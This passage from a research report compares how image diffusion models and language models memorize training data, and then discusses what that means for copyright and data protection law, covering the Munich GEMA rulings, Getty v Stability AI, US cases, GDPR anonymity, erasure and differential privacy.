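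Flat directions therefore contain more than verbatim text. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether OLMo has memorized individual sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. They also don't claim that the edit erases anything completely, and the average recitation grew from 6.6 tokens to 13.3 when they shifted the starting point of the prompts.

They tested the same edit on vision transformers, so their account may apply to images too. However, the researchers used classifiers, not generators, and trained them on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the photographs. Like Maini and colleagues' classifiers, these models memorized labels rather than pictures. The edit reduced the share of the random labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled photographs, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on unseen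 photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently learned general rules that the memorized labels overrode. The experiment did not test whether an image generator keeps its copies in flat directions.

### Sharpness in image generators

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a different kind of curvature in models that do generate images. They took all the second derivatives of the denoising loss with respect to the picture instead of the weights, and summed their squares. Their models were trained on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet photographs, or on 128 or 10,240 CelebA portraits.

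Average curvature on training images rose as the models began to copy, though it was already rising while the share of copies was still flat. With CelebA, curvature on unseen portraits diverged from curvature on training portraits at about the point where copying accelerated. With ImageNet, the gap between curvature on unseen and training images peaked only when most models were already copying heavily, so the peak would be a late warning. The ordinary loss on unseen photographs gave no warning, because it kept falling throughout training.

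The first images a model copied had higher curvature than the others. Later, when the model was reproducing every training image, an image's curvature didn't predict how often the model copied it.

For individual images, Sule and colleagues therefore propose comparing the log-probability a model gives an image after training with it and without it. A difference of 4.6 would mean that including the image made it 100 times as probable. They derive an upper limit on this difference that depends on the curvature of the model trained without the image, measured at that image, multiplied by the squared distance to the nearest other training image. They call this a plausibility argument because it rests on many assumptions and other terms in the limit could be larger. An upper limit also can't show that high curvature makes a model memorize an image. When they retrained models without the ten most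 copied images, the effect on the loss roughly followed the curvature until late in training, then diverged from it.

These results don't confirm Merullo's account for image generators, because sharpness in the input and sharpness in the weights are different properties. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input x by a weight w and has the loss (wx − y)². The second derivative of the loss is 2x² with respect to the weight and 2w² with respect to the input. With x = 10 and w = 0.1, these are 200 and 0.02, so the loss is sharp in the weight but nearly flat in the input. Jeon and colleagues measured a third property, the curvature of the log-probability of noisy images, when they found sharp peaks around memorized images.

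The studies also average curvature differently, which explains why memorization goes with high average curvature in one and low average curvature in the other. Sule and colleagues reduce each image's curvature to a single number before averaging, so sharp images raise the average even if they are sharp in different directions. K-FAC averages each direction separately across examples, which dilutes the curvature in any direction that only one example uses. For the 100 items above, averaging each item's sharpest curvature gives 100, while averaging by direction gives 1.

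### Generation as recall

An associative memory is a network that restores a stored pattern from a damaged version. In the classic model, which John Hopfield described in 1982, every state of the network has an energy, and the network changes its state step by step to lower it until it reaches a local minimum. Such a minimum is called an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin. A pattern with a large basin can be recovered even from a badly damaged copy.

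Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, compare diffusion models with a modern type of associative memory that can store many more patterns. For stored patterns ξ₁ to ξ_K its energy is

E(x) = −(1/β) · log Σᵢ exp(−β‖x − ξᵢ‖²)

where β determines how sharply the network separates the patterns. Moving x downhill by half the gradient gives

x − ½∇E(x) = Σᵢ wᵢξᵢ, with w = softmax(−β‖x − ξᵢ‖²)

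If the stored patterns are the training images and β = 1/(2σ²), this is the formula for the ideal denoiser, which in this sense is an associative memory for its training set. The formula also has the form of an attention head, with x as the query and the patterns as both keys and values.

The two-point training set from earlier, with "images" at −1 and +1, shows how the basins depend on the noise level. With σ = 0.5, applying the denoiser tanh(x/σ²) repeatedly takes an input of 0.2 to 0.66, then 0.99, then 0.999. Every positive input ends up near +1 and every negative one near −1. With σ = 1.2, the same input goes to 0.14, then 0.10, and approaches 0, which isn't in the training set. Physicists call an attractor that matches no stored pattern a spurious state.

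The formula also gives repeated examples an advantage, although Pham and colleagues don't discuss this. If +1 appears 100 times in the training set and −1 once, the denoiser becomes tanh(x/σ² + ½ log 100). With σ = 0.5, repeated denoising then ends near +1 from every starting point, including −1. The rarer point has its own basin only at lower noise levels.

### Copies, spurious images and new ones

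A trained network is not an ideal denoiser, so Pham and colleagues tested whether real diffusion models have spurious states too. They trained models on four collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and churches), using 38 training set sizes for each. From each model they generated four times as many pictures as it had trained on, then sorted the pictures into three groups. A memorized picture has a near-duplicate in the training set. A spurious picture has a near-duplicate among the other generated pictures but not in the training set, which suggests the model keeps producing it. A generalized picture has no near-duplicate in either set.

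As in earlier experiments, copies gave way to new pictures as the training sets grew. Spurious pictures were most common at intermediate sizes. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, which the model generated repeatedly although the training shirts had either two sleeves or none. The associative-memory account predicts this intermediate stage, while a simple contrast between copying and generalizing does not, so finding it in all four collections supports the account. The exact numbers depend on how many pictures are examined, since a larger sample turns up more duplicates. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham's doctoral thesis, reports that doubling the number of generated pictures revealed more spurious ones near the peak but left the overall trend unchanged.

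To estimate the size of a basin, the researchers added noise to a generated picture and found the largest amount from which the model could still restore it. Memorized pictures generally had the largest basins, spurious pictures had smaller ones, and generalized pictures had very small ones. Large differences in volume can come from small differences in radius, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and in that many dimensions a radius only 1% larger gives a volume about 20 trillion times as large.

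There is much less evidence from Stable Diffusion. Pham and colleagues selected a few pictures by hand and found that the energy minima were sharpest for exact copies, intermediate for "candidate spurious" pictures, and flattest for new pictures. But their candidate spurious pictures resemble a training image except for details such as the colour of the curtains or the pattern of a rug. They may therefore be template copies, like those Webster found, rather than new attractors. Searching the whole training set for each of them would help show which they are.

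Cyclic denoising tests the account more directly by repeatedly adding noise to a picture and checking whether Stable Diffusion restores it. Sharma and Martiniani found that, without a caption, some known memorized images survived this process while others were lost. The images that survived are therefore attractors even without a caption, and the others may be attractors only with one.

### Basins around sentences

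In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) extended the account to text. Their models learn to repair sentences in which some tokens have been replaced with random ones. These models have no explicit energy function, so the researchers needed another reason to expect basins of attraction.

They start from a simple network whose neurons have the value +1 or −1, each set by the sign of a weighted sum of the others. Suppose nine neurons, each with a weight of 1, push a tenth towards its correct value of +1. The weighted sum is 9. Flipping four of the nine lowers it to 1, and the tenth neuron is still correct, but a fifth flip makes it wrong. With a larger margin, a neuron stays correct after more flips, so the basin is larger.

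Training such a network to predict each neuron from all the others changes the weight between neurons l and m in proportion to

x_l · x_m · [1 − tanh(M_l)]

averaged over the training patterns. Here M_l is the margin for neuron l. The product x_l · x_m is the classic rule for storing patterns, which strengthens the connection between neurons that agree. The bracket is 1 when the margin is 0 and about 0.005 when it is 3, so training concentrates on whatever the network hasn't yet stored securely. Ordinary likelihood training can therefore create basins, at least in this simple network.

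The researchers looked for them in real models. They trained models on increasing fractions of a standard text collection, replaced tokens in some sentences, and counted how many each model restored. With little training data, the models repaired training sentences perfectly and rewrote unseen ones. With more data, they restored fewer tokens in training sentences and more in unseen ones, until the two rates were the same. Larger models needed more data to reach this point, as larger image models do.

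Pham and colleagues warn that restoring an unseen sentence doesn't prove the sentence has a basin, since the model may have predicted the missing words from context. They also count a good alternative word as a failure. A model might repair a sentence it would never produce from pure noise, so these rates don't measure extraction.

The account also doesn't fully explain memorization. Large models mostly generalize but still memorize particular passages, and once training and unseen sentences have basins of similar size, basin size no longer distinguishes memorized text from other text. The experiment varied the amount of data but not how often individual sentences appeared, so it doesn't show whether a repeated sentence would keep a larger basin than other sentences.

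### Does the account reach left-to-right models?

Ordinary language models also train by maximizing the likelihood of each token, and transformers already have the structure that Pham and colleagues' argument depends on. The thesis also makes this connection to language models, but its experiments cover only diffusion models. The connection is incomplete because the simple network predicts each neuron from all the others and updates it repeatedly, while an autoregressive model predicts each token from only the earlier ones and can't go back to correct mistakes.

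Researchers also use "associative memory" for single components of a language model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites work that treats each feed-forward layer as a set of keys and values, where a neuron's incoming weights are the key and the vector it adds to the output is the value. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro cite theoretical results in which a group of attention heads acts as an associative memory that holds more when there are more heads. These descriptions concern a single lookup inside one layer and don't imply that the whole model settles into a training passage as a Hopfield network settles into a pattern.

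In an autoregressive model, the closest equivalent of a basin would be the set of prompts that lead to the same passage. Models in Huang and colleagues' experiments often still recited a passage after a word in the prompt was replaced, but in Stoehr and colleagues' experiments a single replacement could disrupt recitation. Replacing a growing share of the prompt, for both memorized passages and equally predictable unseen ones, would measure the size of this set, much as Pham and colleagues did for sentences.

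### When the prompt controls the output

Diffusion models and language models are most clearly alike in how they respond to the prompt. A memorized caption largely determines the image a diffusion model generates, and a memorized passage leads a language model to give nearly all the probability to one token at each step. In both, some attention heads behave unusually.

Much of this similarity follows from what memorization is. To reproduce a 50-token passage 95% of the time, a language model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.999, whatever circuit produces them. Likewise, an image generator that returns one picture for a caption must depend heavily on the caption and very little on the noise. Confident, uniform output is evidence of memorization, but it doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

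The attention measurements also sound similar but measure different properties. Lian and colleagues measure how much a head's attention changes when the caption is removed, while Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measure how concentrated it is. A head that spreads its attention over four tokens as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) with a caption and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) without one gets the highest possible score on Lian's measure but isn't saturated. A head with (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) both with and without the caption is saturated but scores zero on Lian's measure.

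Neither kind of model shows a consistent attention pattern for memorized examples. In GPT-2-XL, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that attention was slightly more concentrated on average for memorized passages than for others. After pruning, it was less concentrated on average, although memorized passages still produced more saturated cases per head. In diffusion models, Ren and colleagues found that memorized captions draw attention to the summary tokens at the end of the prompt, but *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports less attention to the end marker early in generation for memorized examples. It concludes that no fixed rule for redistributing attention suits every example and every type of memorization.

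Studies have linked copying to a few heads in image generators, while Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed hundreds from language models. This difference may come from how the researchers searched rather than from the models. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro were looking for heads that a model could do without, not for the smallest set that would stop recitation. Eichin and colleagues stopped most recitations in their sample from Pythia 1B by silencing one head.

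### What the two kinds of model share

The strongest argument for a common mechanism is that, in both kinds of model, an example that makes up a larger share of the training data has more influence on the weights. But the two kinds of model could still store memorized examples differently.

Even for text alone, the evidence gives little reason to expect that models store memorized data in the same place. Huang et al. and Eichin et al. point to the lower layers of Pythia, whereas Merullo et al. got their best results by editing layers in the last third of OLMo. Some of this variation may come from the methods, since a layer where an edit does little harm isn't necessarily the layer that stores the text.

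Comparing how the models respond to damage to their weights is also misleading. An image still counts as a copy when every pixel is slightly wrong, but a single wrong token ends an exact recitation of text. The same damage could therefore appear to remove a passage from a language model while leaving an image generator's copy recognizable.

In the table, "shown" means researchers changed something and observed the effect, and "suggested" means the evidence is a correlation, a simplified model or an indirect test. "Untested" means none of the experiments described so far addresses the point.

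| | Image diffusion models | Autoregressive language models | Common to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An example's share of the training data, and long training: shown in small models | Repetition and the amount of other data: shown | Share of the training data: shown |
| Storage | A few very active neurons: suggested. Flat weight directions: untested | Lower layers and MLPs: suggested. Flat weight directions: suggested | Same form of storage: untested |
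| Trigger | Caption: shown. Other text embeddings: shown | Preceding text: shown. Rare words as a signature: suggested | Strong dependence on the prompt: shown. Same kind of attention head: untested |
| Reproduction | Return to the training image as an attractor: shown for a few images | Correct tokens helping to predict the next: suggested. Attractors: untested | Recall from an associative memory: suggested for diffusion models of images and text, untested for autoregressive models |

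The gap in the storage row would be the easiest to start filling. K-FAC needs only activations and gradients, so researchers could apply Merullo's edit to an image generator and check whether it removes memorized copies without harming the model's ability to generate new pictures. They would then have to search for adversarial embeddings that still produce the copies, because an edit that only stopped captions from triggering them would otherwise look successful. Running the same edit on a diffusion language model and an autoregressive one trained on the same text would show whether flat directions matter equally in both kinds of generation.

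## What does this mean for copyright and privacy law?

Copyright law restricts copying, and data protection law restricts what organizations do with information about identifiable people. Under both, it matters whether a model's weights contain the examples it has memorized. If they do, a company that distributes the model also distributes those works or personal data, even if no user ever sees them. Otherwise, the law can apply only to the model's outputs and the copies developers make while collecting and processing training data.

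Two European courts ruled on the copyright question a week apart in November 2025. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data. The courts reached these apparently contradictory rulings on very different evidence.

### Song lyrics in GPT-4

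GEMA, a German society that manages the rights of composers and lyricists, brought the Munich case against OpenAI. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs under sections 15, 16 and 19a of the German Copyright Act. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics, but OpenAI denied that the models stored them.

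The court inferred from ChatGPT's output that the model had stored the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, a simple request for a named song's lyrics could make ChatGPT produce large parts of them almost word for word. Some answers contained invented lines, mostly at the beginning or end, but the songs remained recognizable. The matches were too long and complex to be a coincidence. The court held that fixing a text as probability values is a form of reproduction. GEMA didn't have to show which parameters held the lyrics.

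A duty to locate the text would have been almost impossible to meet, because even researchers haven't located a single passage. The court's inference is also technically sound. A song title contains almost none of the lyrics, so unless the chatbot looks them up online, they have to come from the weights.

The court was also right not to insist on perfect output. Another commentary, Mondaq's *munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by chatgpt*, reports token probabilities that were often close to 100%. Even if a model gives every token of a 300-token lyric a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the whole text without an error only about 5% of the time, compared with about 74% at 0.999 per token.

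OpenAI argued that its models produce only probability distributions and that the final text depends on the user's prompt and random sampling. According to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, the court held that OpenAI can be liable for the outputs because it controls how the system works.

OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court accepted the exception for copies made while assembling training data, but not for training the model itself. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court reasoned that the exception allows temporary analysis but not lasting copies in a model.

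### Photographs and Stable Diffusion

The London court in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) did not rule on Getty's claims about training and outputs, because Getty, a picture agency, had dropped both before the judgment. It dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the United Kingdom, and the outputs claim after Stability blocked the prompts that produced the outputs in question.

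The remaining copyright claim relied on sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which prohibit importing or dealing in an "article" while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy". Under section 27, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because Stability had copied its photographs to make them, though it didn't argue that the weights contained the photographs.

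In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, because the Act defines copying to include storing a work electronically in any medium. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work (Adde, 2026). She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", as quoted in IRIS, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory.

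That description relies partly on an expert's comparison of Stable Diffusion 1's weights, which take up 3.44 gigabytes, with one of its training datasets, which takes up about 220 terabytes. The weights are too small to contain all the training images, but they have ample room for a few hundred. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images, and that a network can use some of its weights to memorize individual pictures while the rest represent general patterns. But the High Court had no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's photographs.

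The ruling therefore doesn't settle what happens when a claimant can prove memorization. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted 94 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The owner of one of those images could argue, on the judge's reasoning, that the weights are an electronic copy of it, but would still have to prove that the importer or dealer knew this or had reason to believe it.

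Getty won part of its trade mark claim, which concerned generated pictures bearing its watermarks. Because the same watermark appears on many photographs, a model could learn to draw it without memorizing any one of them. The claim depended on what the generated pictures showed, so the court didn't need to find that the model had stored any photograph.

### Appeals and later rulings

Neither copyright ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed, and according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026), the company argues that the court misunderstood how AI models work. OpenAI says they learn statistical relationships and store no retrievable copies. The case is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

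On 16 December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had previously considered for an AI model. The Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty's reading prevails, memorization will be irrelevant to this kind of claim, because a model could be an infringing copy without containing any work. Future claimants will have to prove memorization if Stability's reading prevails.

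On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, which generates songs from text prompts. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report in a journalists' union newsletter, lists four infringements of six compositions: copying for training in the United States, memorization in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original but still count as copies. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that the court considers a stored work a copy if a simple open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. Suno has said it will appeal.

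Both commentaries contrast the Suno decision with the *Getty* ruling. The two courts describe models differently, but the Munich court ruled on works that users could retrieve, while Getty had presented no such work.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. On 3 November 2026 its Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave a non-binding opinion. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on articles from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that he still thought the text and data mining exception covers training in principle, if the developer had lawful access and the owner hadn't opted out.

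That view is an argument against the Munich court's narrower reading of the exception. Even so, a court could allow training but object to a lasting copy of a particular work in the finished model.

The rest of the opinion concerns a chatbot that retrieves news articles while answering a question. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, the Advocate General thinks such an answer can infringe a publisher's rights if it recognizably reuses so much of the article's wording that the user no longer needs to read the original. The reused text comes from the website, not the weights, so a ruling on this point wouldn't decide whether a model contains what it has memorized. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, expect the judgment within months.

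### Is a memorized work a copy?

*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the book-extraction study, and the law professor James Grimmelmann, makes the most developed argument that a model can itself be a copy of works in its training data. American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with the help of a machine if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model meets this definition for every work it has memorized. They count a work as memorized if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They don't conclude that every such model is unlawful, since the law permits some copies.

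Statistics can specify a particular text, so the reply that weights hold only statistics doesn't rule out that they hold a song's lyrics, though it fairly describes most of what a model learns. If a model gives nearly all the probability to each successive token of the lyrics, those probabilities determine the lyrics as surely as the numbers in an MP3 file determine the sound.

A better version of this reply is that no separate part of the network corresponds to the work. The localization experiments partly support this, because the weights that pruning methods select for one image overlap heavily with those they select for others. But the American definition doesn't require a separate part. A compressed archive can use the same dictionary entries for many files and still contain each of them.

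Another reply is that the user causes the copy by writing the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model reproduces some works much more readily than others, unlike a video recorder, which copies whatever the user puts into it. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, wrote out nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a few opening words.

The objection hardly matters when the input is a plain request for a song's lyrics. It is much stronger when the input is elaborate, because optimized inputs have made both Stable Diffusion and Llama 2 produce content they had not memorized. A claimant who relies on an unusual input should therefore show that the same method fails, or needs far more effort, on comparable works that were not in the training data.

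Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court interpreted "reproduction" too broadly and undermined the text and data mining exception by treating a side effect of training as copying. Memorization is usually unintended, but EU law exempts incidental copies only if they are also temporary, and a memorized text stays in the weights for as long as the model exists.

Those who accept that weights can contain copies still have to decide how easily a work must be recoverable to count as copied. By one statistical measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only a small part of the book would reliably appear within a realistic number of tries. A rule that requires only that reconstruction be possible would cover many more copies than one that requires retrieval with a simple prompt.

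### Memorization in American law

The US Copyright Office takes a position close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's in *Generative AI Training*, a report it released in pre-publication form in May 2025. In its view, whether copying a model's weights can infringe copyright in a work depends on whether the model has retained or memorized substantial protected expression from that work. The same weights could therefore be a copy of some training works but not others. The Office's view doesn't bind the courts.

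In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (August 2024), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss artists' claims that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their works. The artists cited research on extraction, and the judge held that storing a work as a mathematical representation didn't rule out infringement at that stage. The decision let the case continue but made no finding about what the weights contain.

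In June 2025, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled that Llama could reproduce too little of the plaintiffs' books to matter. Thirteen authors had sued over the use of their books to train the model, but experts couldn't get it to produce more than about 50 words from any one book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues similarly found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized very little of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff. The result might have been different if J. K. Rowling had been a plaintiff, because they found that the same model had memorized almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book.

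In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week, the judge assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the authors' books. He still ruled that training them was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. One reason was that the authors didn't allege that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic had installed software to prevent this. Under this approach, a model can lawfully contain a copy, so proving memorization isn't enough by itself to win the case.

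More recently, a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct start-up in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal research service. The court stressed that the case didn't involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in generative AI cases.

### When is a model anonymous?

Memorized examples often concern identifiable people. Most of the images that Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion were photographs of a recognizable person, and the experiments with Enron e-mails recovered addresses and phone numbers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so developers have a strong incentive to show that their models are anonymous.

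In *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and asked authorities to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from its training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

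This test depends on how well a model resists attacks, not on where the data are stored. The Board lists several attacks that a developer might test, including regurgitation of training data and membership inference. A low average rate of memorization isn't enough to pass, because one person's phone number can be easy to extract from a model that reproduces almost none of its other training data.

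The Hamburg data protection authority had taken the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper of July 2024. It argued that language models store no personal data, because they break text into tokens and keep only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, storing a model doesn't count as processing personal data, and people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data, but thought that such attacks might take disproportionate effort.

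The argument about tokens is weak, because an e-mail address is still personal data when a model produces it in six pieces, just as it is when someone types it letter by letter. The argument about effort is more serious, because the researchers in the Enron experiments gave the models the 100 tokens that came before each address, which most outsiders wouldn't have. That justifies testing each model under realistic conditions, as the Board requires, but it doesn't justify declaring all language models free of personal data.

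### What a request for erasure could require

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organization has processed it unlawfully. If a model contains no personal data, as the Hamburg authority argues, the developer can comply with an erasure request by deleting the person's records from its datasets and preventing the chatbot from revealing them. If the model does contain the data, the request may also apply to the model's weights.

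A filter that blocks a person's name may protect that person quite well in practice, but it isn't erasure, because the weights stay the same and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter. Pruning and fine-tuning change the weights, but experiments give good reason to test further before accepting them as erasure. Searches recovered nearly all the images that NeMo had supposedly removed from Stable Diffusion, and some language models reproduced unlearned text after a little more training on other material.

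A regulator could check a claim of deletion by asking for the same tests that researchers use, including other prompts, repeated sampling and brief retraining. The tests need to compare the deleted content with data that the model never saw. The claim fails if the content is still much easier to recover than the unseen data.

A model can contain a recoverable image without endangering anyone's privacy. Searching for adversarial embeddings can show that an image is still in the weights, but only someone who already has the image can run the search. A model could therefore fail a strict test of erasure and still pose little risk of disclosure. Cyclic denoising is more worrying because it can recover memorized images without the original image or its caption.

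Retraining without the person's data is the most reliable form of erasure, and by far the most expensive. The Board doesn't require it for every request, but *Opinion 28/2024* notes that authorities can respond to unlawful training by ordering a developer to delete part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model, so it reduces the need to remove data later. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

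Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result from D′ is in S] + δ

The result can be the finished model or anything it generates. A small ε means that someone who examines the model can hardly tell whether the record was in the training data. The term δ allows for a very small probability that the limit fails.

Suppose a ten-digit phone number appears in only one record. A model that never saw it would guess it with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. With ε = 2, training on the record can multiply this probability by at most e², or about 7.4, so it stays below 1 in a billion (plus δ). Even with ε = 8, which is a weak guarantee by most standards, it stays below 1 in 3 million (plus δ). These limits apply to any attack, including those not yet invented, whereas an extraction test covers only the attacks the tester tried.

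The usual method comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi and colleagues, 2016). At each training step, the program calculates the gradient for each example separately and shortens any that exceed a fixed length. It then adds random noise to their sum. Unusual examples tend to have long gradients, so shortening them makes it harder for a model to memorize a rare passage after seeing it once.

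Differential privacy protects a record less when the training data contains copies of it. If a record appears k times, the effective ε is k times as large. With ε = 2 and 100 copies, the record could change the probability of a given training outcome by a factor of up to e²⁰⁰, so the guarantee offers no meaningful protection. Duplicated records are also the ones models memorize most, and differential privacy protects them poorly unless the developer removes duplicates or treats all the records about one person as a single unit.

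Differential privacy also makes models worse. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In Google's tests, the model didn't detectably reproduce training text, but it performed only about as well as models trained without privacy protection five years earlier. The loss is likely to be greatest for rare subjects because, as Feldman argued, learning about them may require memorizing single examples.

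Differential privacy helps less with copyright than with privacy. It limits the influence of each web page, but a song's lyrics may appear on thousands of pages, and the model can still learn them from all of those pages together. It also has to be part of training, so it can't repair a model that already exists.

### When storage and removal matter

The table shows which legal questions depend on how a model stores a memorized example and which don't. It assumes that a court or regulator follows the Munich court on copies and the European Data Protection Board on anonymity.

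| Legal question | Does it matter where in the network the example is stored? | Does it matter whether the developer can remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does an output infringe copyright or disclose personal data? | No | No |
| Do the weights contain a copy of the work? | No, if a simple prompt retrieves it | No |
| Is the model anonymous? | No | No, only how likely extraction is |
| Has the developer erased the data? | No | Yes |
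| What can a court order the developer to do? | Only if it makes removal easier | Yes |

Whether memorized data can be removed matters most for the case in the last row. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. A filter on ChatGPT's answers could satisfy the first part of that order but not the second. If the order is upheld on appeal, OpenAI will have to obtain a licence, remove the lyrics from the models, or run the models on servers outside Germany.

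German and American law also allow courts to order the destruction of infringing copies. A court has little reason to order a developer to destroy a whole model if the developer can reliably remove one song from it. If removal is impossible, the court has to choose between destroying a model that is mostly lawful and leaving the copy in place, perhaps in return for payment. Locality matters only indirectly, by affecting whether removal is possible. A developer who had confined repeated text to a separate group of neurons during training, as Ghosal and colleagues did, could delete that group and keep the rest of the model, but would still have to show that no one could recover the text.
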